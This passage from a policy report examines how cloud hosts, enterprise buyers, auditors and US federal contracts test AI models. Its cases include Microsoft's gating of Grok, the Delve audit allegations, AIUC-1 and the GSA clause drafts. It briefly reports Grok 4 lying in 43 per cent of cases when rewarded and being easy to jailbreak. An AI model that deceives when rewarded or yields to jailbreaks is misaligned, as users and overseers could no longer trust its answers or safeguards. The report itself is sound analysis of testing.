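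Microsoft's treatment of OpenAI is consistent with favouritism but doesn't prove it. Microsoft puts OpenAI's models in the same directly sold group as those of Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, so they fall under the same internal review. A close partner can also hand over a model weeks before launch, which would let the host finish testing by release day. Microsoft was also quick to offer new models from Meta and Mistral. A better test of favouritism would be how a host treats a model that did badly in its own evaluation when it owns part of the developer. Microsoft has published warnings about Grok, but there are no known equivalents for an OpenAI model. This could mean either that OpenAI's models are safer or that Microsoft is gentler with them.

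Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but in Foundry it evaluates OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, because it classes Anthropic's as another company's product.

### Biology, hacking and loss of control

Microsoft's findings about Grok cover offensive or harmful content and jailbreaks. They don't cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it could act against its operators' wishes. Those are the hazards a single business customer is least able to test for.

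xAI's card has some results on them, and they aren't all comforting. With safeguards removed, the web version of Grok 4 answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of practical virology, compared with 22 per cent for human experts. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols. xAI points out that such tests measure knowledge, and that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes, where access to a model made no significant difference to the multistage task, supports that caution. In a separate test of honesty, Grok 4 contradicted its own stated beliefs in 43 per cent of cases when the situation rewarded lying. xAI did no testing for radiological or nuclear weapons.

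In addition to the model's training, xAI used filters across all its products to block requests for help with critical steps toward biological and chemical weapons. These filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so when another company hosts it, someone has to install them or an equivalent there. xAI tested its own website and programming interface, but its model card doesn't cover the version Microsoft runs on Azure. Microsoft's filter mainly looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A customer worried about biological misuse would want to know which of xAI's filters run on Azure, and whether anyone has tested the model there by seriously trying to bypass them.

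The two kinds of finding also matter more together. Expert knowledge of virology is less worrying in a model that reliably refuses to share it, but Microsoft found that Grok was easier to jailbreak than its competitors. If a host measured only jailbreaks and a developer measured mainly knowledge, both could publish accurate reports without anyone estimating how much practical help an attacker could get from the product on sale.

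Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security and large-scale public safety risks has to be done with governments, which have expertise that companies lack. She was speaking after Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let US and UK government institutes test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

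This division of labour makes sense for classified threats. It is less convincing for other threats, because a company that can build a frontier model can also hire virologists and hackers, as several have. It also doesn't cover developers outside the agreement, such as DeepSeek, so customers can't assume that a government team examined DeepSeek's models before a US host began selling them.

### A delay followed by a sale

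The four levels of response don't quite fit hosts, because here the buyer often runs the tests itself. The table classifies each case by the strongest response that public evidence supports.

| Model in Foundry | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Microsoft lists them without evaluating them, and customers rely on Anthropic's reports | Disclosure |
| OpenAI's models | Microsoft evaluates them and usually sells them from release day | Testing |
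| DeepSeek R1 | Microsoft examined the code and red-teamed the model, then released it quickly | Testing |
| Grok 4 | Microsoft red-teamed it, held back general sale, published a warning and switched on its filter | Gating (delay and conditions) |
| Grok 4.20 | Microsoft evaluated it, published a stronger warning and made safeguards compulsory | Gating (conditions only) |

Optimists about testing by cloud hosts can point to Grok 4. Microsoft wanted the model, and Nadella had personally pushed for the previous one, but the company gave up weeks of sales, limited early access and told customers that the product was worse than the alternatives. Vendors of library databases rarely made such admissions on their accessibility forms. Microsoft took these steps without needing a law or a government contract, and a business customer could act on the warning by choosing another model from the same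 catalogue.

A sceptic would reply that the model went on sale anyway. Microsoft hasn't published scores from before and after its work with xAI, so its claim to have improved the design is hard to check. The delay may also have had more to do with the Hitler posts than with test results, since a host probably wouldn't want to launch Grok in the same month. Microsoft then left most of the remaining work to customers, who had to write safety messages, keep the filter running and do their own evaluations. In effect, its conditions applied to customers, and xAI could sell the model as it was.

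That last point is probably the sceptic's strongest. Microsoft's language changed from "should" for Grok 4 to "require" for Grok 4.20, but the stricter rule binds the customer and needs enforcing. Microsoft says in its general documentation that customers can turn off the content filter on some types of deployment. If the same is true of Grok, the requirement depends on customers following their terms or on Microsoft checking that they do.

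xAI, meanwhile, learned in September 2025 that Microsoft would sell a model it had ranked below all the others. The company therefore had little commercial reason to make the next version safer, and Microsoft's verdict on Grok 4.20 suggests that it hadn't caught up with its competitors. Duflo and her co-authors saw something similar among Gujarat's factories, where plants slightly over the pollution limit expected no serious penalty and carried on as before. xAI could also reach customers without Microsoft, through its own service and a federal purchasing agreement.

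Endicott's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft has since begun testing Grok models inside Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Grok is off by default, so an organisation's administrator has to enable it. All models undergo Responsible AI testing first, according to techAU's *Microsoft adds SpaceXAI’s Grok LLM to Copilot across Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*. The trial excludes customers in the EU and the UK, but techAU attributes this to data protection and regulatory assessments rather than to the safety findings.

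The tests seem to have changed how Microsoft sold Grok 4, but there is no good evidence that they changed the model much. Microsoft could show whether they did by rerunning its July attacks on the version it sells and publishing both sets of results. It could also announce, before the next evaluation, a jailbreak rate above which it won't sell a model, so that xAI would know the consequence of a bad score in advance.

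Cloud hosts may delay or reject models more often than the public record shows. Reporters cover a delay to a famous model, but a small developer that fails a review has little reason to announce it, and the host has no catalogue page for a rejected model where it could publish the result. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google reported how many models they evaluated, delayed and rejected each year, even without naming them, customers could judge whether Grok 4 was a rare case or one of many that mostly went unreported.

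## What enterprise customers ask for and what they check

Cloud hosts leave much of the safety checking to their customers. A bank or hospital usually begins with a security questionnaire, because it already sends one to most suppliers that will handle its data.

### From questionnaire to contract

Suppose the hospital group wants to buy Corvane's medication assistant. Its purchasing office sends Corvane a form with 200 questions, mostly about passwords, encryption, backups and staff, with a few about AI at the end. The form draws on an industry template, so Corvane has answered most of it before. The table gives five of the questions.

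| Hospital's question | Document Corvane sends | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see our patients' records? | SOC 2 report | Security analyst |
| Will you train models on our data? | Data-processing terms | Privacy lawyer |
| Who is responsible for AI risk? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Compliance officer |
| How did you test for harmful answers? | Model card | Security analyst |
| Will you tell us when the model changes? | Draft contract clause | Contract lawyer |

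The security analyst can probably spot a weak password policy, but she isn't trained to judge whether 500 pharmacy questions are a good test. The hospital's pharmacists have that training, but nobody has sent them the model card.

Software can answer many of the questions. Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, has an AI tool that fills in these forms. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, pointed out that even a hostile reviewer had acknowledged that the tool automated 70 per cent of a security questionnaire. At that rate, a person at Corvane would still have to answer 60 questions on the hospital's form.

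A certificate can still decide who wins a bid, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, so a supplier without one has good reason to get one quickly. Once the reviewers have approved Corvane's file, the lawyers negotiate the price, liability and use of data. These negotiations are the hospital's best chance to make the sale depend on the pharmacists' 300 questions, but if only the lawyers and the security team are involved, nobody may think to do so.

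### What the auditors examine

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the supplier's controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months, for example by picking 25 employees who left and checking how soon the supplier closed their accounts.

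Before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certification body reads the company's AI policies, interviews staff and samples records. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company has to say which it applies and explain why it leaves out any others.

| Part of the standard | What the supplier has to show | Nearest thing to a test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2: security (always included) | It controls access, watches for intrusions and manages software changes | Perhaps an attempt to break into its network |
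| SOC 2: availability (optional) | The service stays up and recovers from failures | A trial recovery from backups |
| SOC 2: processing integrity (optional) | The system processes data completely, accurately and on time | Checks on outputs, if the supplier made them a control |
| SOC 2: confidentiality (optional) | It protects and deletes confidential data as promised | None |
| SOC 2: privacy (optional) | It handles personal data as promised | None |
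| ISO/IEC 42001: leadership and planning | It has an AI policy, named responsibilities and a way to assess risks | A risk assessment, possibly on paper |
| ISO/IEC 42001: impact assessment | It considers how its systems affect people and society | A written assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001: system life cycle | It defines how it will verify and validate its systems | Whatever tests the supplier chose |
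| ISO/IEC 42001: data, suppliers and customers | It records where data came from and who is responsible for what | Checks on data quality |
| ISO/IEC 42001: review and improvement | It audits itself and corrects faults | Whatever monitoring the supplier chose |

Nothing in the table requires a company to test whether its model could help someone make a virus or break into a network. The life-cycle requirement comes closest, because if a developer wrote tests for biological misuse into its own procedures, the certification body could check that they took place. But the developer could instead write in much easier tests, and Corvane could probably satisfy the requirement with its pharmacy exam.

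Some firms that sell these audits make the same point. The accounting firm Sensiba says in *AI Accuracy* that traditional SOC reports don't validate an AI model's logic or bias. The page promotes a service to fill that gap. The AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Auditors could then ask more about how a supplier manages AI, but they wouldn't necessarily test a model.

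The large developers already hold these documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all say on their websites that they have SOC 2 Type 2 reports. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Amazon had obtained one covering Bedrock a few months earlier. Outside graders faulted xAI for having no procedure to act on a breach of its safety thresholds, but a buyer can't use a SOC 2 report to distinguish xAI from developers that have such a procedure. The report is still useful for checking data security, which is its real purpose, since a hospital needs to know who can open its patients' records.

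### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is worth even less if nobody did the audit properly. In the spring of 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve of selling compliance that existed only on paper. Two MIT students had dropped out in 2023 to found the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve said in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it had more than 1,700 customers.

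A former client of Delve who uses the name DeepDelver alleged that the company generated fake compliance reports and relied on auditors who were fronts for foreign certification mills. In *Delve*, DeepDelver also alleged that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. The clients named there include AI companies such as Lovable and Bland. Some of Delve's clients handle Americans' health data, as The Tech noted, so a false report could leave a company wrongly believing it complied with federal privacy law.

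Delve denies the allegations. It says it only collects evidence and gives auditors access to it, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes its ready-made policies and board minutes as templates for customers to edit. Kaushik called the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data, fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, but he also wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automation that interacted with audits, and offered every active customer a free new audit and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into its systems. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which Delve's other founder described as "parting ways".

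The central dispute is about reports that look alike. In December, Delve's clients received an email with a spreadsheet said to contain hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports, which the sender called identical. According to Inc., Kaushik confirmed the leak but told clients that their reports were still valid. Delve says companies following the same standard will naturally have documents with similar structure and wording. This is plausible for a password policy, but less so for an auditor's findings about two different companies. One Delve customer, the dictation company Wispr Flow, described gaps "between policy and implementation", which is almost exactly what Bromley and Powell meant by policy–practice decoupling.

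The AICPA distinguishes shared wording from copied work. It classes SOC 2 audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures as "nonconforming" because the auditor didn't respond to each client's own risks. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't name Delve, an AICPA official complains that some firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms. The AICPA has accounting firms review one another's work, and it now tells reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly fast audit, to compare several SOC 2 audits by the same firm, often about five.

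Reviewers need to compare audits because a single audit can't reveal copying. Suppose a firm copied three in ten of its audits from the same template. A random sample of five would include at least two of the copies about 47 per cent of the time. If the firm had copied six in ten, the figure would be about 91 per cent. A reviewer who finds copying can mark the audits as nonconforming, and the firm may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work.

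A large bank with thousands of suppliers could search their reports for matching test results, but a hospital that receives only Corvane's report has nothing to compare it with. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says fabricated audits are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how common they are. It advises buyers to ask which systems the auditor covered, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also advises them to be curious when dozens of companies all report zero incidents. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) tells buyers to evaluate the scope, the rigour of the tests and the findings. This advice is sensible, but a buyer who followed all of it would still learn only about the supplier's security.

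### A certificate that includes tests

AIUC-1 is an attempt to make certification of AI products depend on testing them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells certification, auditing and insurance, launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC authorised, reports that more than 60 security chiefs from large companies belong to the consortium behind the standard. Buyers thus helped write it and don't each need to write their own.

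The standard has six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. An outside auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, which involve thousands of hostile prompts and scenarios based on real incidents, and then issues the certificate. It repeats the tests every quarter, which is more frequent than a yearly audit, but if Corvane changed its model the day after a test, the new version could be on sale for almost three months before AIUC tested it.

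AIUC also decides who may audit. The accounting firm Sensiba received full accreditation in November 2026, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Sensiba (2026) pointed out that AIUC-1 covers a particular agent, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That is an improvement for a hospital, which wants to know about the product it is buying.

Suppliers are starting to collect both kinds of certificate. Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, promotes its AIUC-1 certificate to security, legal and procurement teams, and also holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Fieldguide, 2026). KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews KPMG staff. CFO Dive reported that a KPMG official called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it didn't eliminate risk. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification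 with AIUC, which the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The scheme is in a pilot phase, and the AICPA expects a full launch in early 2027.

If a customer's demand leads Corvane to get an AIUC-1 certificate, it has produced new testing, which a SOC 2 report would not. It could also produce gating, if AIUC withheld the certificate until Corvane fixed a fault and the hospital refused to buy without it. We lack evidence that this happens. Neither Schellman's nor Sensiba's announcement gives a pass rate, the number of successful attacks or a list of fixes. A buyer should ask for all three. An agent that resisted 99 per cent of 5,000 attacks would still have failed 50 times, and the hospital would want to know whether any of those failures involved a dose.

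AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and sells the certificate. It therefore has an interest in keeping its customers happy, as did the auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the factories they audited.

Insurance could correct for this if whoever sets the test also pays when a certified agent does damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer expects to pay $400,000 a year in claims for Corvane's agent. Testing exposes some faults, Corvane fixes them, and the expected claims fall to $100,000. If the premium also falls by $300,000, Corvane has a reason to test that doesn't depend on whether hospitals read the results. But the incentive weakens if AIUC collects the certification fee and another insurer pays the claims.

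Insurance also does little about the largest harms. If a policy pays out at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $10 million accident as in a $10 billion one. Catastrophic misuse could fall under the standard's societal impact principle, but a test of an agent's refusals wouldn't measure the underlying model's abilities.

### Customers that run their own tests

The best argument that pressure from enterprise customers produces real testing comes from customers that don't rely on certificates. A hospital, for example, has records of its patients and their outcomes, so it can sometimes test an AI system on the hospital's own tasks better than the developer can.

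The University of Michigan's hospital tested a tool from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the tool. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The tool raised an alert in 18 per cent of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 per cent. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

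Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the tool as a hospital should before using it. But in 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data, according to the health news site STAT. Other pressures, including critical press coverage, may have contributed, but the changes came after a customer had tested the product and the results were public. The tool isn't a language model, and the hospital tested it only after it was in wide use.

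Other hospitals also test their models, as the Michigan hospital did, but many don't. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) covers 2,425 hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of these, 65 per cent used predictive models. Among those users, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test. The hospitals reported this themselves, and they could answer "yes" after anything from a quick look at a spreadsheet to a year-long study.

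Independent figures for language models are much harder to find. The hospital survey covered predictive models, and it didn't measure how many businesses read system cards or have refused a purchase on safety grounds. Customers' refusals, like those of cloud hosts, may mostly go unreported, while suppliers announce their certificates. This probably makes the market look more dependent on paperwork than it is.

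Banks have had a stronger reason to test, because their supervisors ask to see the work. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling US banks to have their models validated by people who neither built them nor depended on them. The validators were to examine the reasoning behind a model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers will default and 5 per cent do, the bank has to find out why.

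The guidance also applied to models that a bank bought. Banks were to ask the vendor for its test results and validate their own use of the product. If the vendor kept the model's workings secret, the bank had to rely more on other methods, such as changing the inputs to see how the outputs changed. The bank could then limit its use of the model or stop using it. A supplier that wanted the bank's business therefore had to give the bank's validators enough information or access to assess the model.

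The supervisors wrote this guidance for models that produce quantitative estimates, such as credit scores. It suits a language model that helps decide on loans better than one that drafts emails, because a bank can't check an email against a later outcome the way it can check a loan decision. Validators also look for problems that could harm the bank and its customers, such as a model inventing a borrower's income, so the guidance gives them no reason to test for catastrophic misuse.

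## What government contracts require of AI developers

The bank guidance makes the buyer responsible for testing. US federal policy does the same for some uses of AI, but the contract terms that bind developers mainly require documents and promises. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs federal agencies' management and spending, set most of this policy in three memoranda in 2025.

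### Tests that agencies have to run

OMB issued the first two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 covers the AI that agencies use, and its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before an agency starts such a use, it has to test the system in a way that reflects real conditions, assess the likely effects and arrange human oversight. OMB expected many vendors to keep their models closed, so an agency without access to the model can send queries to the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. An agency that can't meet the requirements has to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

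On paper, this requirement reaches the level of gating, but the duty falls on the agency. If a federal hospital wants to use the medication assistant from Corvane, the invented developer in earlier examples, to help set doses, the hospital has to test it first, and Corvane may have to answer some questions. If the hospital only uses the assistant to draft newsletters, it doesn't have to be tested. Neither use would lead to a test of whether Corvane's model could help someone make a virus, because the hospital only has to check that its own use is safe. OMB's memorandum also excludes national security systems.

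M-25-22, OMB's memo on purchasing AI, encourages agencies to try out competing systems before choosing one, and tells them to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks afterwards. Much of the rest protects the government's data and its ability to change suppliers. Such a contract may require a developer to cooperate with an agency's tests, but the memo doesn't tell agencies to make developers run new tests.

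### Documents about political neutrality

Federal buyers' demands on developers are more specific about politics. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and it shouldn't slant its answers towards an ideological position ("ideological neutrality").

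OMB turned the order into purchasing policy in December 2025 with M-26-04. An agency that buys a language model must now obtain the developer's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases it can ask for more, such as evaluation results. Trump's order had already told OMB to let developers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The government largely asked for documents, so the sceptics' usual complaint that suppliers substitute documents for the work a buyer wanted largely does not apply here.

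The Energy Department's neutrality clause, which Tillipman describes, goes further by making termination a possible penalty for noncompliance. A developer that accepts the clause is attesting that it will comply.

The Defense Department followed in October 2026 with standard wording for its own contracts. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, officials may require the same four kinds of document that OMB listed. For riskier uses, they may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. Officials can tailor the wording to each purchase, so the requirements for the same model may differ between contracts.

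The Defense guidance also gives a contractor 15 business days to respond after the department notifies it in writing that an answer appears to break the principles. Corvane could spend that time drafting a letter that disputes the complaint. The department would still have some leverage, because it treats compliance as a material term and can act if a vendor fails to make a required correction.

A developer could satisfy these requests by submitting a current system card and a few policies. This would be disclosure, regardless of the quality of the tests reported in the card.

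The neutrality rules may have encouraged developers to test their models for political neutrality, the one property the rules name. OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published its own in November, less than four months after Trump's order. Both companies had other reasons, including complaints from users, so the timing is only weak evidence that the order had an effect. If the order did have an effect, that supports the optimistic view that buyers can get tests of the things they ask about, though the federal government had asked about ideology and not about weapons or hacking.

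### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can also ask a developer to remove limits on its model. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Complying would have ended Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, which led to the supply chain designation and the order to stop using its products.

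Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He also argued that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law didn't yet adequately address this. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. They could also point to the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing before anyone uses such a weapon.

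Amodei's argument about weapons resembles gating with the roles reversed, since the seller cited a safety weakness as a reason to restrict the sale. The Pentagon also had a reasonable point, because a company that has never run a military operation may be a poor judge of what one needs. But the designation went well beyond choosing another supplier, and another developer might conclude that telling the Pentagon a model isn't ready for something is risky.

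The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which Anthropic denied. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the Pentagon's designation. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had retaliated against it for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. The government had also designated the company under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend it while the case continued. After these provisional rulings, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not under Pentagon contracts. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for the disputed uses.

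### GSA's first draft

GSA published a draft contract clause, 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026, about a week after the break with Anthropic. It was for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies across the government buy commercial products. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned contractors. A developer whose ordinary terms banned a lawful use couldn't have held an agency to that ban.

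GSA also wrote that the system itself "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's "discretionary policies". It added that this didn't require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The exception covered only some of the safeguards that developers use. Refusals that a model learned in training are in its weights, so a developer could have left those alone. But many developers also give the model standing instructions or run a separate filter alongside it, and they can change either without touching the weights. xAI, for example, runs filters against requests for help with biological weapons. If no law required such a filter, an agency could have argued that it was a discretionary policy and that xAI had to switch it off for government users.

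A developer could answer that making a biological weapon isn't a lawful purpose. But filters are imprecise, and one that stops an attacker may also stop a government scientist working on a vaccine. The government had an interest in preventing that, and agencies also need to analyse malware and extremist propaganda that a commercial chatbot might refuse to discuss. A developer could have given vetted scientists an unfiltered version and kept the filter for everyone else. The draft let the two sides revise this part of the clause for a particular order, but only if the agency agreed.

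Elsewhere in the draft, GSA wanted agencies to know when safeguards were weakened. A contractor had to report any change that materially reduced "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use or the quality of the outputs, and describe how it had evaluated the change. The report was due within seven days of the contractor identifying the change. If Corvane loosened a filter on 1 May and discovered the effect on 10 June, its notice was due on 17 June. Corvane might never discover the effect if it didn't test the new version, and then it would never have to report it.

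The draft's section on documents has a similar limit. An agency could ask for system cards, performance figures, known biases and the methods a developer used to test for political bias, but the contractor had to supply only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If Corvane had never tested its assistant on questions about drug interactions, it would have no results to send, and GSA's wording wouldn't require it to produce any.

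One provision in the draft did impose a duty to test, though a weak one. The contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system's outputs were regularly evaluated against verified factual sources, as part of a process for improving the detection of bias, poor performance and illegal content. The draft set no pass mark or number of questions, so a developer could have met this duty by checking whether the model knew the dates of past elections.

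The penalties also put neutrality ahead of safety. An agency could suspend a system over any performance issue, but the contractor had to pay for its removal only if the agency ended the contract over the unbiased AI principles. Under this part of the clause, at least, Corvane could have owed removal costs for a slanted answer about immigration but not for dangerous advice about insulin.

### The drafts of June and September

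GSA published a second draft of the clause on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", reflected the clause's clearer focus on protecting the government's data. GSA removed the ban on foreign AI components. It also pulled back the "any lawful" licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reported that GSA had also removed terms related to developers' safety guardrails but kept the government's right to test without warning.

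Contractors still objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that companies reselling a model can't guarantee its neutrality or force its maker to disclose anything. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticised the draft, including its treatment of open-source AI, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

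ACT (2026), a technology trade association, asked GSA to disclose the benchmarks it would use and to give contractors time to correct a failure. GSA could publish the topics, scoring method and pass mark while keeping the test questions secret, so developers would know what to fix.

GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The table follows the terms most relevant to testing.

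| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Detailed mandatory duties | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Documents on request | Existing documents, including methods of testing for political bias | Kept, with an exception for trade secrets | Still covers methods of testing for political bias |
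| Government's own tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept | Kept |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | "At any time" |
| Cost of removing the system | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 per cent of the order |
| Companies covered | Contractor answers for every service provider | Four defined roles in the supply chain | Subcontractors that handle government data |

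Much of the argument over the final text was about politics. Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but worried about the government's right to look for "unsolicited ideological content", since officials could use the phrase against views they dislike.

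GSA also narrowed which purchases the clause covers. According to Mondaq (2026), it applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause does not cover a consultancy that uses a chatbot in its own back office.

### Whether the final clause requires a safety test

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes a clause in which the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for safety, among other things. The clause allows an agency to test the model but apparently doesn't require the developer to run its own safety tests. No such requirement appears in FedScoop's quotations from the clause or in the summaries by Mondaq and other lawyers.

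The duty closest to a safety testing requirement is that a contractor must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy. A contractor would have trouble showing that it had done so without measuring accuracy. But GSA doesn't name a test, and accuracy doesn't protect against misuse, because a model is more dangerous when the instructions it gives an attacker are correct.

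The seven-day rule on reporting weaker guardrails was kept. It is useful because an agency that receives a notice can rerun its own tests on the new version.

Most of the other duties in the final clause concern data. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists limits on where a contractor may store government data and a ban on training with it unless the contract allows this. Contractors must also report a security incident within 72 hours. One provision helps with oversight of the model by requiring a record of the steps a system took to reach an answer. An agency could use that record to investigate a bad result, but only after the system was in use.

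Contractors can satisfy some of the clause with statements from other companies. They have to use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors and show compliance through contract terms, documented checks and subcontractors' attestations, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. They can also rely on existing FedRAMP, audit or certification documents, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out. Those documents mostly cover security, which suits a clause about safeguarding data.

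The rule on subcontractors may also not cover the company that knows the most about a model's safety. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. Suppose an agency buys a tool from a reseller, a cloud host runs the model behind it, and Corvane trained that model but never sees the agency's questions. The reseller has to pass terms on to the host, which handles government data, but apparently not to Corvane. This makes sense for protecting data, but it doesn't help an agency that wants Corvane's test results, and the reseller remains responsible for a model it can't inspect.

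Whether the clause leads to real testing depends on how agencies use their right to run assessments. In March, GSA specified that it would test a system as set up for government users, and that contractors had to provide the tools for this. A federal hospital could therefore test the version its staff use with its own medication questions, instead of relying on a model card that may describe a different version.

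Automated tests of a working product are much less informative about dangerous capabilities, because its safeguards are on and a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer. These tests can't replace tests of a low-refusal version or trials with novices.

The clause also doesn't specify what happens after a bad test result. In June, GSA had tied suspension to performance issues, but the final text lets the government suspend use "at any time". This gives an agency more power but weakens the link between test results and suspension. The agency can keep using a model that fails, and it can suspend a model for other reasons even if it passes. A developer would take that second risk seriously after the Anthropic dispute. A published threshold would give Corvane a better reason to fix its model.

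The financial penalty is modest. If an agency ended a $2 million order because of a breach, the contractor would owe at most $500,000 for removing the system. Corvane, in the earlier example, saved $2.8 million by producing paperwork instead of real tests. That penalty wouldn't change its decision, but losing many government customers at once might.

GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in November 2026, and formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come. GSA could use the rulemaking to require developers to report the results of named safety tests on the version they sell, a small addition that would let agencies compare products.

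### Canada, the UK and the European Union

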